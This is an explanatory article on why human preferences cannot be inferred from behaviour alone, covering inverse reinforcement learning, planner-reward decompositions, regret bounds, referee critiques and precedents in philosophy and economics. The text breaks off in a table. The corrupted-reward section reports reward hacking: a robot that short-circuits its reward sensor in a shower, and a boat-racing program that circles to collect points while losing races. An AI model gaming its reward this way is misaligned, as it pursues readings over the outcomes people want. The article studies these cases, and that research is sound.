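# The impossibility of inferring human preferences from behaviour alone, and the research agenda that followed

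## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a machine learns to act so as to maximise the total. In IRL, an observer has the behaviour and tries to infer the reward function. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) introduced the problem to machine learning. AI safety researchers later took an interest because writing down everything that humans care about looks hopeless, while examples of humans acting on what they care about are everywhere.

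People make mistakes, and an observer who does not know which actions are mistakes cannot tell what the person was aiming at. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that even a complete record of someone's behaviour is compatible with any goal if the person's way of planning is also unknown. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann did this work at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2019 Armstrong followed the theorem with a research agenda for finding the missing information in people's mental models.

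### Reward, planner and policy

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an example, slightly simplified here. Alice leaves home to find dinner. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, which happens to run past a doughnut shop, and when she reaches the shop she goes in and eats there.

To reason about Alice, an observer first needs a description of the world she acts in that leaves out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a Markov decision process without reward (MDP/R), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there. In Alice's case, the states are places in the neighbourhood,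 the actions are taking a step in some direction or going in to eat, and the starting state is her front door.

The reward function $R$ gives each action in each state a mark for how good it is by Alice's own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann keep these marks between −1 and 1. In this example, dinner at the cafe is worth 1 to her, a doughnut 0.6, and everything else 0. A policy $\pi$ specifies the action she would take in every state, including states she never reaches.

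The planner $p$ maps a reward function to a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$, and represents all of the person's rationality and bias. Given Alice's rewards, a perfectly rational planner returns the policy of walking past the doughnuts, but Alice's own planner evidently returns a different policy. A planner and a reward function that together produce a given policy are called a planner-reward pair, or a decomposition of that policy.

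The last definition is regret, the reward that someone loses by following one policy instead of the best one:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward a person can expect from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the same quantity under the best policy for $R$. Alice could have had 1 from her front door and got 0.6, so her regret is 0.4. This figure is correct only if we have the right $R$. If we score the same walk by the rewards of someone who likes doughnuts best, the regret is zero.

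### Copying and inferring

Reproducing what Alice does requires none of this machinery. A machine can learn her policy directly, as a table of what she does where, which researchers call imitation learning or behavioural cloning. But a copy of Alice is no better at getting dinner than Alice is, so it eats the doughnut too. A machine with her reward function could get her to the cafe, and outperforming the person is one of the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give for wanting a reward function. Another is that a reward function can transfer to new situations. If the cafe moves across town, a policy learned on the old map is useless, but the numbers 1 and 0.6 still apply. They are also much shorter than a list of actions for every street corner, and a person can read them and object.

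For some purposes, though, the inferred reward function does not need to be right. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm that observes an expert, tries to recover the expert's reward function, and outputs a policy that does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even if it never finds the true reward function. Abbeel and Ng had in mind tasks like driving, where a good driver balances several goals and would struggle to write down how much weight each one gets. A machine that only has to drive as well as the expert, on similar roads, can do so with the wrong weights.

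So it matters what the inferred reward function is for. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ends of a spectrum. At the narrow end, a machine learns what someone is trying to do in the task at hand, such as fix a bug without introducing new ones or find a time on Tuesday that inconveniences nobody. At the ambitious end, it learns a person's preferences about the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. In IRL terms, the goal of ambitious value learning is to find a utility function (a score for whole outcomes or histories, which does the same job here as a reward function) that a powerful machine could safely maximise.

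Nearly all work on learning preferences, including most of IRL, is narrow value learning, according to Rohin Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* Shah defines it by its result, a machine that behaves as people want in some limited domain but is not expected to cope with radically new situations. Ambitious value learning has to cope with them, and Christiano points out that this means extrapolating to questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others. He doubts that there is always a unified fact about what a person wants. He also thinks that narrow learning may go further than it seems to, because a machine might learn a robust version of a modest goal like "keep the user in effective control of their AI systems" and use all its abilities to pursue it, without anyone having settled the harder questions about what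 people want.

The theorem is a much bigger problem for the ambitious project than for the narrow one. A machine meant to do better than Alice needs information about which of her actions to improve on, and no copy of her behaviour contains that explicitly.

### What a perfectly rational agent leaves open

Even for an agent that never errs, behaviour underdetermines reward. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy: for any observed policy there is a large set of reward functions under which the policy is optimal. Their central theorem describes the set exactly. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the reward depends only on the state, a policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

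$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0$$

$P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, $P_a$ is the table when it takes action $a$ everywhere, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the long-run value of each state under the policy. The inequality means that, from every state, the agent's own choice leads to states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. These constraints are linear in $R$, and they are usually satisfied by a whole region of reward functions rather than a single one.

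Amin and Singh sort the remaining ambiguity into two kinds. One, which they call representational unidentifiability, is mostly a matter of units. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves an optimal agent's behaviour unchanged in every possible environment. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), for example, are the same incentives on different scales. Amin and Singh also include the case of an agent that gets zero reward for everything. Any behaviour is optimal for such an agent, so no experiment can rule out the all-zero reward function. They therefore require an algorithm to succeed only for agents that do care about something.

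The other kind, experimental unidentifiability, arises because the observer has not seen the agent in enough environments. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y, which lies on one of the shortest paths, carries a smaller reward that the agent picks up in passing. The observer cannot tell which from this maze alone, but can find out by moving the walls. In Amin and Singh's example, the agent's behaviour in a second maze shows that y is rewarding, and its behaviour in a third shows that it will settle for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

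They then prove that an experimenter who can arrange the environment freely can remove this second ambiguity completely. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, halving the number of candidates each round until only the best state remains, and finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the experimenter then lets the agent either stay there for certain or take a lottery that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1 - \alpha$. The value of $\alpha$ at which the agent switches gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The experimenter can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

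Real experimenters have less power than that. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, where the experimenter could move only walls and the highest reward was 10, the best estimate from any single maze was off by more than 5 somewhere on the grid. Still, the result shows that IRL is not hopeless in principle, provided the agent is optimal. Every step of the procedure takes the agent's choice as proof of which option is better, and that assumption would fail at the first step for Alice at the door of the doughnut shop.

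### Noise and bias

The usual way to allow for human error is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality: the assumption that people choose better options more often, with random errors. In the form that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) use in *Human irrationality*, the probability that a person in state $s$ takes action $a$ is

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the action, meaning the reward it brings now plus whatever the person can expect afterwards. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to"; dividing by the sum over all available actions gives proper probabilities. The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ choices are completely random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfection. If Alice has only two options, a cafe worth 1 and a doughnut worth 0.6, she picks the cafe about 60 per cent of the time at $\beta =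 1$, 88 per cent at $\beta = 5$ and 98 per cent at $\beta = 10$.

The model has justifications other than convenience. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions a statistical one, that the formula is the distribution with maximum entropy (roughly, the one that adds the least extra assumption) among those that match certain constraints from observed behaviour. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cundy and Filan describe another, that the formula gives the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between its options and has a limited amount of energy, set by $\beta$, to find out which is best. They also note that researchers have used the model with some success to explain how people bet.

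The formula cannot separate $\beta$ from the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the choices the same. Most researchers just pick a value for $\beta$. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, report that this is still normal practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Using a constant $\beta$ there means assuming that everyone is equally reliable on every question.

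The deeper problem is that the model allows only random error. For any positive $\beta$, the better option is still chosen more often. An observer who uses this model and sees Alice eat doughnuts two evenings out of three must conclude that she prefers doughnuts, and a year of such evenings will only make the observer more certain.

Yet her behaviour is also consistent with preferring the cafe. In a psychological model called hyperbolic discounting, a reward at delay $d$ counts for $1/(1+d)$ of its full value. Suppose the doughnut is worth 0.6 and the cafe 1, and the doughnut shop is three steps from Alice's door and the cafe five. From home, the doughnut counts for 0.6/4 = 0.15 and the cafe for 1/6, or about 0.17, so she sets out intending to go to the cafe. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for the full 0.6 and the cafe, two steps further on, for only 1/3, so she goes in for the doughnut.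 Under the same model, a person takes \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow but prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), only exponential discounting, where each extra day shrinks a reward by the same factor, avoids such reversals.

Evans and colleagues contrast Alice with Beth, who has similar preferences and the same weakness but anticipates it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. An observer who assumes optimal planning would wrongly infer that Beth likes long walks.

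Errors like Alice's do not average out, because they all go in the same direction. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model of this person could predict tomorrow's smoking almost perfectly and still be wrong about what they value.

One remedy is to build the bias into the planner, as Evans and colleagues do for hyperbolic discounting. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse than drawing no inference at all. But the modeller has to know which bias to include. Alice would take the same walk whether she wanted the cafe and discounted hyperbolically or wanted doughnuts and planned flawlessly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as a third ambiguity, in addition to Amin and Singh's two. It is worse than either because watching Alice in more neighbourhoods may not remove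 it.

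## Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem takes one line to state. For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ that turns that reward function into that policy:

$$\forall\, \pi,\ \forall\, R,\ \exists\, p:\quad p(R) = \pi$$

The proof also takes one line. Let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$ for any $R$.

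An observer can therefore suppose anything about what Alice wants. Perhaps she hates doughnuts, has no interest in cafes and wants most of all to stand on a particular street corner in the rain. There is still a planner under which a person with those preferences takes the same walk and eats the same doughnut as Alice.

The second half of the theorem is that, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that policy. So behaviour puts no restriction on the reward function and very little on the planner. A planner that returns "stay at home" for every reward function cannot be Alice's, because she went out, but any planner that produces her walk for some reward function remains a candidate.

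### Why more observation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly. No real observer does, but the assumption separates the problem of inferring wants from the ordinary problem of having too little data. An observer who knows what Alice would do in every state can predict everything she will do, so watching her for another year would add no information.

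Amin and Singh's remedy of moving the walls of the maze fails here. Suppose the observer follows Alice through a hundred neighbourhoods. We can treat these as one large world in which each state records which neighbourhood she is in. Her behaviour across all of them is then a single policy in that world, so the theorem still applies. The same construction covers behaviour that depends on memory, since a state can include everything that has happened to her so far.

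Asking Alice what she wants for dinner does not solve the problem either. Her answer is one more action in one more state, and the observer can fit it to any goal by choosing a planner in which she lies or misjudges her own tastes. Her answer is evidence about what she wants only if the observer assumes that people mostly know what they want and mostly say so. This assumption is sensible, but the observer cannot establish it by collecting more answers.

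### One situation, two actions

Suppose a person has two buttons in front of them and always presses the first. The three planner-reward pairs below all fit this behaviour. Each lists the first button's reward before the second's.

| Planner | Rewards | How the planner chooses | Regret per press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | (1, −1) | Takes the highest reward | 0 |
| Anti-rational | (−1, 1) | Takes the lowest reward | 2 |
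| Indifferent | (0, 0) | Takes the first button regardless | 0 |

All three explanations will always predict the same presses, but they have different implications for anyone who wants to help. If the first is right, the person is doing as well as possible and we should leave them alone. If the second is right, they choose the worse option every time and a friend ought to stop them. If the third is right, it makes no difference what anyone does. The indifferent planner would fit the presses equally well with any other pair of numbers in the middle column.

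An assumption about the planner can narrow down the possible rewards. If we assume the person is rational, the first button's reward must be at least as high as the second's, which removes half of the possible reward pairs. Assuming anti-rationality removes the other half, and assuming indifference removes none. The button presses are the same in all three cases, so the different conclusions come entirely from the assumptions.

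In probabilistic terms, an observer who wants to know how well a reward function explains a policy has to add up over all the planners the person might have:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this quantity is undefined until someone supplies $P(p)$, the probability of each planner before any observation. Suppose our observer considers (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally likely and thinks that, in either case, the person is rational with probability $q$ and anti-rational with probability $1 - q$. The person presses the first button. Under (1, −1) this happens with probability $q$, and under (−1, 1) with probability $1 - q$, so the observer's new probability for (1, −1) is $q$. An observer who started out 90 per cent sure that the person was rational is now 90 per cent sure that the person likes the first button, and will still be 90 per cent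 sure after a thousand more presses.

Probably nobody's mind works like the lower two rows of the table. But we believe this because of a view we already held about how people turn wants into actions, not because of the button presses. Most of the rest of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about whether a general preference for simple explanations could replace that view.

### The cost of choosing for someone

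Now suppose a machine presses a button on the person's behalf without knowing the reward. If it always presses the first and the rewards are (−1, 1), it gets −1 when it could have got 1, a regret of 2. If it always presses the second, its regret is 2 when the rewards are (1, −1). If it flips a coin, its expected reward is 0 in either case, so its expected regret is 1. No other choice of probabilities gives a lower worst-case regret, because a machine that presses the first button with probability $x$ has an expected regret of $2(1-x)$ under (1, −1) and $2x$ under (−1, 1), and the larger of these is never below 1.

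Armstrong and Mindermann state the general version as a bound on regret:

$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\,R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)(s)$$

Whatever policy $\pi$ the machine follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could incur under any reward function. In the button example the largest regret is 2, half of it is 1, and the coin flip meets the bound exactly. (The coin flip needs a setting that allows random policies. Armstrong and Mindermann's definitions formally admit only deterministic ones, so a machine restricted to those would be stuck with a regret of 2.)

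They took the bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies a different problem. Its machine receives rewards directly, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the readings may be wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Another example is a real boat-racing program that scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

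Everitt and colleagues model this by giving each state $s$ a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ between 0 and 1 and a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward into the reading that the machine gets:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

In the shower, the corruption function $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In a state with a working sensor, it returns the true reward unchanged. The machine receives only the observed reward $\hat{R}$, but its performance is measured by the true reward $\dot{R}$. If any true reward function can occur with any corruption function, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

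The proof pairs each possible world with one where the true rewards are reversed. Suppose the robot's sensors read a reward of 1 in both the shower and the kitchen, where it bakes cakes. In the first world, the shower reading is wrong and the true reward there is 0. In the second, the kitchen reading is wrong instead. The robot gets the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so earning more in one means earning less in the other. If it spends all its time in the kitchen, it earns the full reward in the first world and none in the second. If it splits its time evenly, it earns half the available reward in each.

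The same argument works for a machine that is unsure what a person wants, with $-R$ as the mirror image of $R$. A policy's value under $-R$ is minus its value under $R$, so when we add the two regrets, the policy's own values cancel:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}$$

The right-hand side is the regret of the worst possible policy for $R$. At least one of the two terms on the left must be half of that regret or more. Picking the $R$ with the widest gap between its best and worst policies gives the bound.

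The bound means that a designer who assumes nothing about how people plan cannot guarantee that a machine will serve them tolerably well whatever they want. It doesn't estimate how badly inverse reinforcement learning will do in practice, because it concerns the worst case over every possible reward function, including ones nobody takes seriously. For example, a machine that is 90 per cent sure of (1, −1) over (−1, 1) can press the first button with an expected regret of 0.2, compared with 1 for a coin flip.

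Everitt and colleagues did not find their theorem surprising, since readings need have no connection to true rewards if every corruption function is allowed. They then looked for assumptions that would restore the connection. Limiting the number of corrupt states was not enough. Even in easy environments where only two states could be corrupt, both a machine that maximised readings and one that reasoned carefully about which readings to believe could have close to the worst possible regret.

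Giving the robot a second source of information worked. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the value of the shower only while standing in it, so it cannot check whether that value is false. If it can also learn about the shower elsewhere, such as from stories or a supervisor's considered judgement, it can compare what it learns from different sources. If at most $q$ states provide false information, a majority vote among more than $2q$ states must be correct.

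This repair does not carry over easily to Alice, because it depends on the faults staying in particular places. That is plausible for a short circuit in a shower, but Alice's weakness for whatever is nearest affects her choices in every neighbourhood, and quite possibly her answers to questions as well. Everitt and colleagues say that a supervisor who errs systematically is probably better analysed under other assumptions. They add that without any assumption, the machine cannot distinguish a world where no report is corrupt from one where all reports are corrupt in a consistent way.

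### What the referees objected to

Armstrong and Mindermann presented their paper in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The referees' reports are public, and two of the three criticize this part of the work. One referee wrote that Armstrong and Mindermann claimed to introduce a theorem that Everitt and colleagues had already proved. Armstrong and Mindermann replied that the earlier setting was unrelated to reward inference. The referee disagreed, because the earlier paper is about whether a machine can work out the true reward. The referee argued that the planner plays the same role as the corruption function, and that adapting the theorem cannot have taken much work. The referee considered the later argument about simplicity novel and important, and advised emphasizing it instead.

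The referee was right about the regret bound, which the paper now credits to Everitt and colleagues. Theorem 1 also has an easy counterpart in the earlier setting: for any true rewards and any readings, a corruption function that ignores the true reward and returns the reading will connect them. The mathematics is nearly the same, and the more important difference is in what one can reasonably assume afterwards. An engineer can often say which sensors are reliable, but nobody has a comparable list of the situations in which people choose well.

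Another referee doubted that the paper would have much impact, because it offered few solutions. The referee wrote that researchers already knew reward functions are ambiguous, and that the usual methods still perform well enough and come with some guarantees. The referee also complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour but contained no experiments with people.

The remark about performance is fair for apprenticeship learning, but not for a machine meant to outperform the person it learns from. As for the missing experiment, none could support or refute Theorem 1, because the theorem does not depend on how people behave. The criticism that the paper offers few solutions is harder to answer, since it names the need for normative assumptions, illustrates one approach in an appendix, and leaves the rest to future work. The third referee was favourable and valued the paper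 as a theoretical reason to put more effort into modelling human irrationality.

### Hume, and what counts as an "ought"

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is, unless some further assumption connects them. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of this. Behaviour is the "is", the reward function is the "ought", and connecting them requires an assumption about the planner.

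The comparison with Hume is helpful but not exact. Hume was writing about morality, but what Alice wants for dinner looks like a fact about Alice, and a doctor or a close friend might know it without having a view on what she ought to eat. Hume's gap would also remain if we knew every physical fact about her, whereas Theorem 1 concerns only her behaviour and leaves open whether facts about what goes on in her head would narrow down her possible preferences.

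Hume does seem relevant to deciding which of Alice's inclinations to count. Someone who calls her plan at the front door her real preference and her choice at the shop door a lapse is making a value judgement as well as describing her.

### Interpreting a speaker

Philosophers of language met a similar problem in the 1970s. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who doesn't know a group's language but can tell which sentences its speakers hold true, and in what circumstances. Whether people hold a sentence true depends on both what it means and what they believe. If a speaker assents to a sentence only when it is dry, the sentence may mean that it is dry, or it may mean that it is raining and the speaker may mistake dry weather for rain. Like someone watching Alice, the interpreter has two unknowns and only one kind of evidence.

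Davidson answered with the principle of charity, which says we should interpret people so that most of their beliefs are true and consistent by our own standards. He thought nobody could begin to interpret anyone without this principle, so he did not treat it as a hypothesis that evidence might overturn. David Lewis extended the problem from sentences to the whole person. He asked how the complete physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis also applied charity to desires. He thought we should suppose that Karl wants roughly what we would want in his place, and that he has reasonable grounds for what he does.

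Davidson made the same argument about preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he compared "preferred to" with "longer than". If lengths were not transitive, so that A could be longer than B and B longer than C without A being longer than C, it would be unclear what measuring length meant. Similarly, we have to interpret people's preferences as transitive or give up the idea that we are talking about preferences.

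The principle of charity lets an observer reject the anti-rational planner in the button example, because that planner makes the person perversely wrong on every occasion. The principle helps much less with Alice. An observer can be charitable about her reasoning and read her as a doughnut lover who plans well, or be charitable about her aims and read her as someone who wants the cafe but gives in at the door, though the second reading may seem charitable only to an observer who shares those aims. Both readings make her intelligible, and the observer cannot use the principle to choose between them.

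Armstrong and Mindermann reach something close to charity by a different argument. People judge each other's wants and lapses every day, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, they conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They do not say what these assumptions are. Davidson and Lewis offer a first guess, but in a form that only another human could apply, because "what we would want in his place" means nothing to a machine without wants like ours.

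### What economists had already noticed

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Taken strictly, this definition removes Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because if preferring the doughnut just means choosing it, there is nothing hidden to infer. But it also rules out mistaken choices, so a machine designed to help Alice could only give her more doughnuts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not gone this far and instead treat preferences as mental evaluations that explain choices.

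Once preferences are again treated as mental states, inferring them from choices requires assuming that people choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this assumption as a decent approximation in many cases, but they object to taking it too far, because someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

Econometricians found that even if people are assumed to be rational, their choices leave much about their preferences undetermined. They study models in which people make a series of choices with later consequences, such as when to replace an engine. John Rust showed in 1994 that data on such choices cannot determine both how much people discount the future and what they find rewarding. A patient person makes the same choices as someone who cares nothing for the future but whose immediate reward for each action equals its full long-run value to the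 patient person. If Alice is walking towards a dinner, she might want the dinner, or she might enjoy each step in that direction.

In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out what an analyst has to assume to infer payoffs from behaviour. If the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on choice, and the payoffs of one reference action, the data determine the payoffs of the other actions. This result is more useful than a bare impossibility because it identifies what is missing, but it applies only to people who optimise.

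The closest precedent is a theorem in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) title "Choices alone cannot reveal preferences". They too call it trivial. For any pattern of choices from any collection of menus, and for any one of those menus, there is a fully rational person who makes exactly those choices and is happiest when facing that menu. This is because choices from a menu reveal only how its options compare with one another. Adding a large enough fixed amount to the happiness that each option on one menu brings changes no choices, but makes that menu the best one to face.

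An extreme example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful early death. She might be happiest if death were her only option, but no choice she makes could show this. Letting her choose between menus of options does not help, because she wants death to be unavoidable, and choosing a menu gives her a way to avoid it.

Envy is a more ordinary example. Many people in experiments would take \$11 for themselves and \$25 for a stranger over \$10 each. They may not mind getting less than the stranger. Or they might mind, and be happier if someone else handed out \$10 each, but refuse to choose it themselves because they would feel even worse about taking money from the stranger. Kőszegi and Rabin mention a survey in which people reported less satisfaction when the other side got more and their own share stayed the same.

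Unlimited data does not help under either Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem or Armstrong and Mindermann's. The first assumes perfect rationality and lets happiness depend in any way on the menu of options, while the second lets rationality itself vary without limit.

Kőszegi and Rabin thought common sense was enough to settle the case of cake and death. They also thought the traditional assumption that happiness does not depend on the menu of options was good enough for many purposes. Where it is not, they recommended measuring happiness directly.

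Kőszegi and Rabin also had a method for inferring mistakes and preferences together, which *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* illustrates with a woman who bets on coin flips. After three heads in a row, she prefers a bet paying \$85 on heads and \$120 on tails to one paying \$120 on heads and \$90 on tails, even though the second is worth more on a fair coin. After three tails she makes the reverse error, and when she has seen no flips she chooses correctly. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands, she must believe that tails is due after a run of heads.

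Her error then helps us interpret her other choices. After three heads, she turns down a bet that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and takes one that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. Since she expects tails, she is in effect choosing four oranges over five apples. So she likes oranges better, although an observer who thought her rational would have struggled to explain her choice.

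All of this depends on the assumption about dollars. As Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge, she could instead be perfectly rational and just enjoy betting on tails after heads. They reject that explanation because it is psychologically odd and has to be made up after the fact, whereas the theory that she holds a mistaken belief predicts new cases. These are good reasons to prefer one explanation, but we can't get them from observing her bets.

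The method works best on false beliefs about facts. In the chapter *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) describe mistakes as actions people would not take if they could fully assess the consequences. That fits the woman with the coins, but it is less clear that it fits Alice, who may know exactly how the evening will go if she opens the shop door. The chapter's abstract also mentions the fear that mistakes could become a free parameter, which an analyst can adjust to fit any behaviour to any preference. Theorem 1 shows what happens when that parameter is unconstrained.

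According to *How are preferences revealed*, the preferences that would rationalise people's actions are more likely to differ from their actual interests when the choice is passive or complex, when people have little experience of it, when third parties are marketing to them, or when costs and benefits arrive at different times, as with Alice's dinner. The paper also discusses six ways to identify actual interests, including asking people and looking at choices made with better information. The list of cases helps an analyst decide where to look for mistakes, but it is already a set of normative assumptions, drawn from experience with savings accounts and insurance plans and backed by a good deal of common sense.

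### What the 2018 version adds

By 2018, the claim that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want was old, and economists had proved a version of it. Armstrong and Mindermann's contribution was to put all of a person's rationality and irrationality into one object, the planner, and to leave it unrestricted. By contrast, Rust's agents optimise, and the people in Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem never err. Alice's impatience and the gambler's belief about coins are both features of a planner, so a single statement covers them along with errors that no psychologist has described yet. The borrowed regret bound then quantifies the loss from getting the planner wrong.

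The formulation also changes who has to supply the missing assumptions. An economist can dismiss the case of the woman who would be happiest with unavoidable death by appealing to common sense, and readers will agree. A program that infers reward functions has no common sense unless somebody builds it in or finds a way for the program to acquire it. Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism lets researchers ask how little common sense such a program would need.

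## Why preferring the simplest explanation does not help

One candidate for the missing assumption is Occam's razor, the principle that simple explanations are more likely to be true than complicated ones. It requires no knowledge of people, and it usually makes learning possible despite results like Theorem 1. Machine-learning researchers call such results no-free-lunch theorems, after David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 proof that all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

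A guessing game shows how preferring simple explanations can help with prediction. Someone reads out 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and asks for the next digit. If we consider every sequence equally likely, the pattern doesn't help us, because as many sequences continue with 1 as with 0. Suppose instead that we write a program for each sequence and give it a weight of $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the program's length in bits. A program for "alternate forever" might take 10 bits, and one for "alternate for eight digits, then print only 1s" might take 20. Alternating forever then gets about a thousand times the weight, so we should bet on 0.

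Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, on planner-reward pairs and were surprised to find that it fails. They proved that some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour give no sensible account of what the person wants. They also argued, without a proof, that the explanations we would accept are much more complex.

### Measuring simplicity

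Their measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length $K_L(x)$ of the shortest program in the language $L$ that outputs a description of an object $x$. A million 9s in a row have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million rolls of a ten-sided die almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of rolls. A simplicity prior gives each object a weight of $2^{-K_L(x)}$, so every extra bit halves the weight.

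The result depends on the language, but only up to a constant. For any two languages $L$ and $M$,

$$|K_L(x) - K_M(x)| \leq C_{LM}$$

where $C_{LM}$ does not depend on $x$, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other. This constant is usually tolerable in prediction. If the language starts us off with odds of a billion to one against the truth, thirty observations that each favour the truth by two to one will bring the odds back to about even. But between planner-reward pairs that fit the whole policy, whatever odds the language sets at the start are permanent.

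The constant can also be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the right planner and reward function, and every other pair requires an enormously long program. The simplicity prior would then find the right pair, but only because the language's designer already knew it. To exclude such tricks, they restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, but they acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

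### Three explanations that explain nothing

The argument uses three degenerate pairs, which reproduce a policy $\pi$ exactly without saying anything sensible about the person's wants. They need the following ingredients:

- The indifferent planner $p_\pi$ always returns $\pi$, as in the proof of Theorem 1.
- The greedy planner $p_g$ takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward and ignores the future, so $p_g(R)(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_a R(s,a)$.
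- The reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 to the action that the policy takes in each state and 0 to every other action.
- The negative of a planner, $-p$, treats every reward as its opposite, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$.

The indifferent pair $(p_\pi, 0)$ combines the indifferent planner with a reward of zero for everything. It reproduces the policy because its planner does so whatever the reward. On this account, Alice wants nothing and walks to the doughnut shop mechanically.

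In the greedy pair $(p_g, R_\pi)$, only the action Alice takes in each state has a reward of 1. The greedy planner picks that action, so $p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$. Under this interpretation, Alice wants to take each of her actions for its own sake.

The anti-greedy pair $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ negates both the planner and the reward. By the definition of a negative planner, $-p_g(-R_\pi) = p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$. Under this pair, Alice hates every step she takes and chooses it because it is the worst one available.

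A machine that acted on these accounts would be useless or harmful. With a reward of zero, any action would be as good as any other. With $R_\pi$, the machine would copy Alice's choices, including the doughnut, so inferring her reward function would be no better than imitating her. With $-R_\pi$, at every step it would avoid whatever she would have done. The pairs also contain almost no information about her mistakes. Her regret is zero everywhere under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and under the anti-greedy pair she loses 1 at every step.

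### What the degenerate pairs cost

To show that these pairs are simple, Armstrong and Mindermann build them from six basic operations.

| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | a planner $p$ | the pair $(p, 0)$ |
| $f_2$ | a reward function $R$ | the pair $(p_g, R)$ |
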